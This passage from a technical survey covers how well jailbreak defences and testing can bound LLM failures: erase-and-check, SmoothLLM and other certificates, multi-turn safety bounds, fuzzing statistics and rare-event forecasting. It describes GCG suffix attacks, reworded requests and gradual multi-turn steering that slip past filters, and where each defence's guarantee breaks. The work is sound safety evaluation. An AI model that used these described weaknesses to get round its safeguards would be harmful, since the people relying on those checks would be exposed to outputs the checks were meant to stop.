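Larger perturbation sets take longer to check. If the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, a prompt of 50 tokens has 811 versions to check. If the attacker can scatter those tokens, it has about 10¹⁴. With DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for only six scattered tokens. In the suffix case, they also tested checking a random 30 per cent of the versions. This caught more than 90 per cent of GCG attacks, but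 it gives no certificate, because the harmful request without its suffix may be among the versions skipped.

The defence can also raise false alarms. "How do I build a bomb disposal robot" becomes a request for a bomb when the last two words are erased, so the defence blocks it if the filter flags the shorter text. No adjustment can prevent this without weakening the guarantee, because the guarantee covers every suffix, including those that make a request harmless. In the tests, at least 97 per cent of harmless prompts got through when the defence erased only suffixes. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and perhaps few of them turn into harmful requests when their last words are erased.

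### When the certificate assumes a fragile attack

*SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts the vote to chatbots. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks which answers are jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority. The defence depends on an optimised suffix no longer working when some of its characters change.

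The guarantee assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change. The probability that the defence works can then be calculated from how often the random changes hit at least k of those characters.

The SmoothLLM theorem resembles the one for images but is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, and the evaluator measures p on the actual image. The SmoothLLM theorem holds only for attacks that are already fragile, and the defender can't tell whether the next one will be. This assumption is also stricter than it looks, because if an attacker has two working suffixes of the same length for one request, and they differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable.

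Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters. The success rate of attacks fell steadily as more characters changed, but it didn't drop to zero. For GCG attacks on Llama 2 with randomly chosen characters changed, they fitted the curve

0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3 per cent. They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε.

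In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed 95 per cent of the time and accepts ε = 0.05, for which the curve gives k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix about 98 per cent of the time, so each copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. They suggest ten copies, so the model runs ten times for every prompt. By their formula, three copies would be enough to reach 95 per cent, and ten would succeed more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

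That figure is probably too high. The formula requires an ε that holds for the particular suffix, but the curve is an average over many attack prompts. If 5 per cent of suffixes survived any number of changes and the rest never survived six, the average at six changes would still be 5 per cent. But adding copies would not help against the suffixes that always survive, so the defence would succeed at most 95 per cent of the time.

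An attacker who knows about the defence could also look for suffixes that better withstand the random changes. The certificate assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to those changes, which is a serious restriction given that adaptive attacks bypassed the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR, an attack that writes its prompts in ordinary language, is already harder to disrupt and needs a higher k.

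### Swapping words

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies answers against word substitutions. It makes 1,000 copies of a text, keeping a random selection of words in each and replacing the others with synonyms. It then discards copies whose meaning has drifted and takes a vote on the rest. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the model, the certificates covered an average of 1.58 changed words for judging whether a text was positive or negative, 3.51 for sorting news articles by topic, and 1.16 for solving maths problems. *CluCERT* generated the copies about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that used a language model to fill the gaps.

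The proof relies on a changed word affecting only the copies that keep it. This would be true if the choice of replacement didn't depend on the original word. But Wang and colleagues replace words with their synonyms, so if an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the copies that replace the word will draw on synonyms of "polite" instead, and the change can affect every copy.

Wang and colleagues also replace a worst case with an estimate. Suppose there are two possible answers, 70 per cent of copies vote for the winner, and each copy keeps 4 words out of 20. A changed word then appears in 20 per cent of the copies. If all of those copies switched from the winner to the other answer, the winner's share would fall to 50 per cent, a tie, so the worst case gives no certificate. They multiply the 20 per cent by a factor γ, which is meant to be the highest probability, over all substitutions,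 that an affected copy changes its vote. They can't calculate γ, so they use the winner's share, 0.7, assuming that keeping the changed word and voting for the winner are roughly independent. The calculated loss is then 14 points, which leaves the winner with 56 per cent, and the method certifies the answer against one changed word. But the certificate has to cover the words an attacker would choose, and the assumption is least plausible for those words because the attacker chooses them for their effect on the vote.

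### Adding up a conversation

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several messages. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine guarantees for single messages into one for a whole conversation. Let p be the lowest probability, over all safe states of the conversation and all permitted messages, that the conversation is still safe after the next reply. The conversation then stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. If p is 0.95, this bound is 0.60 for ten turns and 0.36 for 20.

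Liu and colleagues hope to improve on this with a property they call safety persistence. They represent each conversation as a point in a space and define its margin as the distance to the nearest unsafe point. Persistence holds with parameter β if, from every safe point and against every permitted attacker, the conversation has a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping a fixed share of its margin after the next turn. The conversation then stays safe for k turns with probability at least βᵏ, which they present as an improvement when β is greater than p.

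β can't be greater than p, which is the lowest probability of staying safe across all safe points. A conversation that stays safe and keeps its margin has stayed safe, so the probability of staying safe is at least β from every safe point. The values reported for Llama 2, 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, are the wrong way round.

A separate formula divides conversations into clusters and treats moves between clusters as riskier than turns within one. This could help if the attacker can't reach the riskiest clusters. Liu and colleagues' final formula combines the two ideas by multiplying the cluster formula by β once for every move. That can only lower the result, yet they report a higher value for the combined formula over five turns (0.36) than for the cluster formula alone (0.34).

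A more basic problem is that the estimates of β are averages, while the theorem requires a value that holds for the worst conversation and the worst message. For each cluster, Liu and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of a conversation and a message and counted how often the persistence condition held. If one permitted message in 1,000 always broke the model, no β above zero would be valid, but 100 random messages would miss that message nine times in ten. Liu and colleagues also derive β from limits on how far one turn can move a conversation, but they concede that this gives a β of zero in many practical settings.

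Liu and colleagues' main results for GPT-4o are lower bounds of 0.55 and 0.32 on the probability that it stays safe over five and ten turns. In simulated attacks, it stayed safe through 78 per cent of five-turn conversations and 62 per cent of ten-turn ones. They take this as confirmation that the bounds hold, but any five-turn figure below 0.78 would have passed the same check. Given these gaps in the argument, the 0.55 is an estimate rather than a certificate.

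Even a flawless proof would have covered very little, because it assumes an attacker who can change at most five characters of a reference message in each turn. The simulated attacks moved gradually from home improvement to picking a lock, which requires entirely new messages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee doesn't extend to such attacks, and that clusters built from 500 safe conversations may not cover where an attacker would steer the conversation.

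### Certificates inside the model

Kezins and colleagues avoid having to define neighbourhoods of text by working with a model's internal numbers. They study three filters for toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each filter turns the text into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space, and passes the list to its last layer. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the filter flags the text.

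Researchers computed the points for 10,000 toxic texts and drew boxes around them. A box contains infinitely many points, but the one with the lowest score is easy to find. It lies at the lower end of the box in each coordinate with a positive weight and at the upper end in each coordinate with a negative weight. If that point scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box, and the box is certified.

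No box passed for any filter, whether it was a single box around all the points or one of several smaller boxes around clusters. Every configuration contained a point that the filter would class as safe. Perhaps no text produces that point, since the worst corner of a box combines extreme values of many coordinates. Kezins and colleagues can't convert the points back into text to find out.

They did find real failures by running the filters on the original 10,000 texts. Some texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. A single box around all the points must contain these failures, so it was certain to fail even without a search for its worst corner.

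The researchers also fitted smooth probability distributions to the toxic points and calculated how much of each distribution the filter would flag at two thresholds. One best balanced misses against false alarms, and the other was stricter, low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set. The table shows these percentages beside the share of the 100 texts that each filter caught at the balanced threshold.

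| Filter | Toxic test texts caught | Coverage, balanced threshold | Coverage, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85 | 90 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| BERT | 86 | 55 | 100 |

For Llama the two thresholds are the same. The coverage figures describe the fitted distributions, which may not match the texts that people write. If Llama really missed 20 per cent of toxic texts like those in the test, its chance of catching all 100 would be about 2 in 10 billion, so the fitted distribution evidently describes that filter poorly. BERT reached 100 per cent at the stricter threshold, but it also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts there.

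The certificates cover only the last layer. They would be more useful if someone could also prove which points the earlier layers can produce from text, but that requires tracking ranges through the whole transformer, and the bounds become too loose to be useful.

### A new request in different words

If erase-and-check uses a filter that flags "Explain how to pick a lock", the certificate covers that sentence with any short suffix added. It doesn't cover "My grandfather was a locksmith. What did he do first when a customer had lost the key?", because erasing parts of this prompt can't produce the original sentence. To find out whether the filter flags the new version, the developer has to test it on requests of that kind.

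The strongest claim that erase-and-check supports is therefore mixed:

for most requests x drawn from D, for every z in the perturbation set of x, not Bad(z).

Here a prompt is Bad if it gets past the defence. A proof covers every z, but the claim about x rests on a sample, and real attackers may not draw their requests from D. Together, these give a much stronger result than a red team finding no Bad prompts after trying some suffixes on the same requests. To prove the universal claim, the developer would also have to show that every harmful prompt lies in the perturbation set of some request that the filter flags.

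One natural remedy is to enlarge the perturbation set to include every text with the same meaning, but Kezins and colleagues regard finding a meaningful neighbourhood of text that is also practical to verify as an open problem. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) consider some changes that preserve meaning, such as typing errors and different prompt formats. They found that random changes like these can shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction, and that subtracting the average shift can make its answers more stable. Their certificates give a limit on how far the values move that holds with high probability when the changes are random. This is useful for accidental errors, but a hostile user can deliberately choose an unlikely change that the certificate doesn't cover.

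## What does a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing tell us?

When no certificate covers the inputs that matter, developers have to go back to testing. Software testers have long dealt with searches that run for weeks and find nothing, and have developed ways to estimate what those searches missed.

A fuzzer typically starts with a few valid files, called seeds, and changes them at random to make test inputs. Böhme and Falk report in *Fuzzing* (2020) that Google had been running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other projects.

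Most fuzzers can also record code coverage, meaning which parts of the program have run so far. A blackbox fuzzer doesn't use this record and keeps changing the same seeds. A coverage-guided or "greybox" fuzzer saves every input that reaches new code and uses it as another seed.

A greybox fuzzer can need far fewer tries than a blackbox fuzzer to find the same crash. Suppose a program checks the first three letters of a file one after another and crashes if they are "BUG". A blackbox fuzzer that fills in the first three bytes at random has one chance in 256³, or about 17 million, of causing the crash on each try. A greybox fuzzer will save the first file that begins with B, because it gets past the first check and so reaches new code. The fuzzer can then change that file to look for the U. If it always changes the right byte, it needs about 768 tries on average to find the crash.

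### Counting what nobody has seen

Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest miss some species, and they estimate how many from the number of species they caught only once or twice. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same statistics to fuzzing. Each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is what the program did with it, such as which path it took through the code and whether it crashed.

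Residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a first bug, begins a chain:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate.

The discovery probability is the chance that the next input does something new, such as running new code. A new bug counts as something new, so the residual risk can't be larger than the discovery probability. The coverage rate is the expected number of new things the next input does. It is at least as large as the discovery probability because one input can do several new things.

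To estimate the discovery probability, imagine n + 1 independent inputs from the same distribution, each belonging to one species. How likely is the last one to belong to a species that the others missed? The order of the inputs is random, so any of them could equally well have come last. An input would have been new in last place exactly when no other input shares its species. Such a species is a singleton. The discovery probability is therefore the expected share of inputs that belong to singletons. In symbols, if species i has probability pᵢ, the next input is new with probability

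Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

and the expected number of singletons among n + 1 inputs is n + 1 times that. With the n inputs we actually have, the estimate is

singletons / n.

This is the Good–Turing estimator. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, it goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

Böhme ran the greybox fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the program had not crashed, and 447 of the paths were singletons, which gives a discovery probability of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths were singletons. The discovery probability was then less than one in a million, or a new path about every 15 minutes. AFL displays only the time since the last new path, which was then 31 seconds.

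If the inputs had been independent, 124.8 million runs without a crash would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a crash was below 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, by the calculation Kaur used for 520 prompts. This is about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. But the discovery probability also indicates how much behaviour remains untested, which matters in greybox fuzzing because each new behaviour changes what the fuzzer tries next.

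Böhme says in a footnote that the statistical claims hold only over AFL's own search space, which depends on its seeds and the changes it can make to them. Someone who builds a malicious image by hand draws from a different distribution, and may need only one attempt to reach a path that AFL would take years to find.

### When one run makes a thousand discoveries

An input usually runs many blocks of code, so it can belong to many species at once. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of runs therefore estimates the coverage rate, which may be much higher than the discovery probability.

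Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program in which most inputs run 20 to 30 blocks, but a rare few follow a path of about 1,000. After 99 runs, four blocks are singletons, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 0.04. Run 100 is the first to take the long path, which raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, a useless limit on a probability.

The reordering argument suggests the fix. A run with at least one singleton would have found something new if it had come last, so we should count the runs that contain singletons instead of the singleton blocks. After 99 runs, the four singletons came from two runs, so the estimate is 2/99, or about 0.02. After run 100, three runs contain singletons, and the estimate is 0.03.

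The statisticians Ma and Chao had already devised this way of counting, inspired by Chinese poems in which certain characters tend to appear together. A fuzzer makes thousands of runs a second, too many to store every block that each run covered, so Lee and Böhme store only the current singletons, grouped by the run that produced them. When a later run covers one of these blocks, they delete it from its group. The count they need is the number of groups that still contain a block.

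They tested this on eight programs from FuzzBench, a standard collection for comparing fuzzers, with coverage guidance switched off. They compared each estimate with how often an equally long stretch of further fuzzing found new code. The new estimator's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. For the database program SQLite, the actual discovery probability fell to one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes on average. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes and Good–Turing's after almost six hours. For the image library libpng, the two estimators were nearly equally accurate because few of its singletons occurred together.

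Lee and Böhme also used four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day. On these programs, the new estimator overstated the chance of finding a new bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, and Good–Turing by roughly 125 to 3,600. Most newly reached code contains no bug, so an estimate based on coverage will usually be too high. This is safer than an estimate that is too low, because a developer who relies on it will test for longer than necessary.

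Coverage can also miss a bug completely. Suppose a program divides by x − 7,777. Every input runs the same line, so after a million runs there are no singletons and the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but the program still crashes when x is 7,777. The chain of inequalities remains true because a crash counts as its own species, but that species doesn't appear in the coverage record until the crash happens. Lee and Böhme avoid reporting zero by treating the number of singletons as at least one. Here, that gives an estimate of one in a million, which reflects only the number of runs.

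### Fuzzers that change as they go

These estimates assume that every input comes from the same distribution. A greybox fuzzer breaks this assumption whenever it saves a new seed. In the example with "BUG", the chance that the next input crashes the program starts at one in 17 million. Once the fuzzer has saved a file that begins with BU, the chance rises to one in 256. The fuzzer may have tried millions of harmless inputs before that point, and counting them makes the estimate of the current risk far too low.

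Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. This also casts doubt on the libjpeg-turbo figures, since AFL is a greybox fuzzer. In 2018, Böhme thought the estimators worked reasonably well despite the bias.

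Correcting for the bias is difficult. In greybox campaigns on the same eight programs, Lee and Böhme tested two estimators from the 2021 paper. One, called Reset, was meant to fix the problem by counting only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved a seed. It understated the discovery probability by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average, which would lead a developer to stop too soon. The other combines separate estimates for each seed. It erred in the safer direction, with estimates typically about 70 times too high, or 33 times with Lee and Böhme's way of counting.

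A different approach is to take a short stretch of the campaign, during which the distribution changed little, and shuffle its records so that they resemble a blackbox campaign. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Lee and colleagues used many such stretches to predict how fast a fuzzer would find new code. On four of five programs, their error was at least ten times smaller than that of a standard method that ignores adaptive bias.

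A longer campaign may also help. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) reports a proof that adaptive bias shrinks as the campaign continues, under assumptions described as realistic.

An attacker policy that trains on its own results has the same bias, and there is less reason to expect it to fade. The original KataGo attacker lost every game against the first defended version until it trained further. Those losses were good evidence of the attacker's ability at the time, but almost no evidence of what it could do after more training. An attacker that has never succeeded may look especially stable because it has no rewards to learn from, but its behavior can start to change after its first success.

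If the tester freezes the attacker after training, fresh, independent attacks support a bound on the success rate of that attacker alone. To cover the training as well, the tester has to repeat the whole training run and count each run as one trial. If ten independent runs all fail to produce a successful attacker, we can be 95 per cent confident that such a run succeeds less than 26 per cent of the time. The bound is this weak even if each run included millions of attacks, because each run still counts as only one trial.

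### The price of the next bug

A longer search may not help much. Böhme and Falk analysed more than four CPU years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs, using the greybox fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer. They found that finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. Extra machines were much more effective at finding the same bugs faster. With 512 machines, the fuzzer would need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in six hours.

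The figures for 512 machines are estimates, made by dividing the recorded times of ordinary campaigns by 512. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so a real campaign on 512 machines would take longer.

Differences in how rare bugs are can explain both results. A bug that each input triggers with probability p takes about 1/p inputs to find, so doubling the number of inputs per minute halves the time needed to find it. But doubling the total number of inputs from n to 2n mainly finds new bugs with probabilities between about 1/(2n) and 1/n. If each such range contains about the same number of bugs, every doubling finds about the same number of new ones.

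Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, and that Google then runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker using the same fuzzer for a month would need 250 million machines to find another five, so each additional bug requires about 2.5 times as many machines.

This may reassure a developer whose attackers have the same tools and no better ideas. But the five bugs are still there, and an attacker with a different fuzzer might find them with little computation. The law is also only an observed pattern. For the program libxml2, coverage suddenly started to grow faster late in the campaign.

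The rule that each doubling of the queries adds the same number of successes may not apply to learned attackers. When Kurakin and colleagues roughly doubled the number of queries, their strongest attacker's successes against the most robust model more than doubled. The rule would have predicted a much smaller increase.

### Estimating how much is left

Testers would also like to know how much of the program a fuzzer could still reach. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so Böhme again borrows an estimate from ecology. If f₁ is the number of singletons and f₂ the number of species seen exactly twice, the number of unseen species is roughly

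f₁² / (2f₂).

After 12 hours, the libjpeg-turbo campaign had found 4,944 paths, with f₁ = 447 and f₂ = 70. The formula gives about 1,430 unseen paths, so the fuzzer had found 78 per cent of an estimated total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, it had found an estimated 98 per cent, which implies a total of about 5,200. That total was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The estimated total was then 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate looks too high.

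Such estimates are hard to test properly because nobody knows how much of a large program's code is reachable. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to test 12 estimators in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, a registered report written before the experiment was run. They would generate 100 artificial programs, averaging 100,000 lines each, in which they knew which code was reachable. On 32 real programs, they would check whether the estimates changed when they grouped the inputs into blocks of, say, 60 minutes instead of 15. A reliable estimate shouldn't depend on this choice. They cite a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and colleagues in which similar estimators failed this kind of check when used to predict how many deliberately planted faults tests could detect.

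In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues fitted six probability distributions to data from seven programs. The distribution that best matched the discoveries estimated reachable code no better than existing methods did. They report that existing methods often overestimate, but *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026), from the same group, reports that earlier evaluations found systematic underestimates. The libjpeg-turbo campaign suggests that both errors can occur, even within one week.

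### Coverage inside a neural network

In ordinary software, fuzzers that cover more code also tend to find more bugs. But code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because its behavior depends on its weights, and a few inputs are usually enough to run every line of code.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei and colleagues, proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. *DeepGauge* (2018), by Lei Ma and colleagues, divides each unit's range of outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. It also counts outputs outside that range. *TensorFuzz* (2018), by Augustus Odena and colleagues, is a greybox fuzzer for neural networks that saves an input if the network's internal values are far enough from all those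 it has recorded.

The evidence that such measures predict failures is poor. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues argued that the many failures found by high-coverage tests came mainly from their designers' search for adversarial inputs, not from the coverage. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of coverage more directly by adding a reward for neuron coverage to existing attacks. Higher coverage led to fewer failures and made the inputs less natural. These experiments predate current language models, which might behave differently, but they give a developer little reason to treat high neuron coverage as evidence of safety.

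Even full coverage would not show that the system is safe. Suppose a danger score is the sum of two units' outputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the system fails if the score reaches 1.5. One test gives a = 1 and b = 0, and another gives a = 0 and b = 1. Both units have been fully active and both tests are safe, but an input with a = b = 1 would score 2 and fail.

Testing one input for every combination of active and inactive units would not prove that other inputs with the same combination are safe. In the example, both units are active at a = b = 0.6 and at a = b = 0.9, but only the first input is safe. With 1,000 units, there are also up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too many to test.

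In some networks, each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the score changes linearly as long as the same units remain active. An algorithm can then calculate the exact highest score for that combination of active units, which proves a limit that the single test can't. Some exact verification methods work this way, but they can't handle large networks, in large part because there are too many combinations.

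A tester could apply Böhme's model to a language model without looking inside it, by sorting its answers into species, but the estimate then depends heavily on how the tester sorts them. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and every differently worded answer is its own species, nearly all of the species are singletons and the estimated discovery probability is close to 1. If the only species are refusals and other answers, and both have appeared many times, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. A program's code provides a fairly natural way to sort its behaviour, but for a chatbot the tester has to invent one. A harmful answer that falls into a familiar category will not count as a discovery unless a judge recognises the harm.

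## How well can sampling bound failures too rare to observe?

Fuzzing results are hard to interpret partly because a fuzzer changes its inputs as it goes. The statistics are simpler when a tester draws every input independently from one fixed distribution. If no test fails, the tester can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but a very low limit requires an enormous number of tests.

### The rule of three

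Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The tester can reject any value of p that would have made a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left satisfies

e^(−pn) = 0.05,

so p = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

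For a model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03 per cent, so the result is compatible with up to 300,000 failures in a billion queries. To lower the limit to one failure per billion queries, the tester needs about 3 billion tests with no failures. If one of those tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 per billion. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent in deployment because people use these models so much.

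### Aircraft software

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

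Suppose the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester began with no opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of another t hours without a failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To establish the same chance for a billion hours, the tester needs a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

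A tester with good reason to trust the software can begin with a more favourable assumption, but the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, a tester who initially gives the software an even chance of running for b hours without failing will, after t₀ hours of failure-free testing, give it an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours. To reach a million hours with a 1,000-hour test, the tester must already give the software an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours. A developer's track record doesn't add much either. If ten out of ten earlier products met the requirement and the tester knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one falls short at one in 12.

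Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered testing many copies of a system that has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce a failure. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough, because the most frequent ones tend to appear first and each later one takes longer to find. For one experimental program, they extrapolated from this trend that the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear.

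The amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs, not the number of hours. A flight controller may read ten inputs a second, so it handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need 16 days of testing for the same ten-hour requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. A language model's developer can also run many prompts in parallel, testing much faster than one user could type. But the deployed model may receive billions of queries a day, so even a very large test covers only a small part of its use.

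### Forecasting from near misses

A tester can learn more from each query by measuring how likely it was to cause a failure, not just whether it did. Language models sample their answers, so each query has some probability of producing a specified behaviour, called its elicitation probability. Two queries may both pass a single test even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion.

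Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Some of these may be errors by the automated judge, since a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63 per cent of requests. However, the judge found a harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9 per cent of requests, so its false alarm rate must have been well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

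Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They keep the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives conditions under which the top of a distribution follows such a line.

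For example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the queries become ten times rarer. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. The developer would expect at least one of 100,000 deployment queries to produce the harmful answer about one time in ten, although no test query did so more than one time in 10,000.

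Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than that of any harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

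Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The true risk was higher than the forecast 34 per cent of the time, so a forecast of this kind is a best estimate, not an upper limit like the rule of three. The method was still much better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time.

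The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues state both limits and suggest using past queries or a small trial release to make the test realistic. They also think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 90,000 queries to a billion is a further 11,000-fold increase, and they didn't test forecasts over that large a range.

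Even if test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the line may not continue beyond the observed scores. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an unusual format that always gets past the model's safety training. A test of 900 queries has a 1.8 per cent chance of including one, while a deployment of 90,000 has an 83 per cent chance. If the test doesn't include one, no one can tell from its ten highest scores that such queries exist.

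Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, had similar difficulties with a fuzzer that looks for large differences between two runs of a program. They explain that extrapolation can support a guarantee about the worst case if the possible values have a fixed maximum. If large values become rarer exponentially, as Jones and colleagues assume for their scores, extrapolation works only over a limited range. If they become rarer more slowly, it may support no guarantee. In an example with only 13 extreme observations, Baez and colleagues calculated 95 per cent intervals for the largest difference over five lengths of further fuzzing. Four of the five intervals lay entirely below the largest difference the fuzzer then found.

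### Making rare failures common

Measuring a small elicitation probability by ordinary sampling is expensive, and so is measuring a small failure rate over many inputs. Importance sampling can reduce the cost of both. To estimate a failure rate under a distribution D, the tester draws inputs from another distribution Q that makes failures more common, then corrects for the difference:

failure rate under D = average over x drawn from Q of Bad(x) × D(x)/Q(x).

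Here Bad(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model fails exactly when the prompt begins with a particular word, which happens once in a million prompts. The tester makes half of the prompts begin with that word and leaves the rest of each prompt as before. Half of the tests fail, but to correct for the oversampling, each failure counts as two millionths, so the estimate is one in a million. A few dozen of these tests give a better estimate than a million ordinary ones.

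Angell and colleagues apply the method to a model's answers. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it more willing to comply with harmful requests. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 answers were enough to measure a probability of about one in 10,000. The comparison can't confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities, because it used only 10,000 ordinary samples per request. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

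Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare failures in tiny transformers with one, two or four layers. They counted it as a failure when a model output a chosen token on a random input. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One of their importance sampling methods adapts GCG, the suffix-tuning attack, to search for inputs that produce the chosen token.

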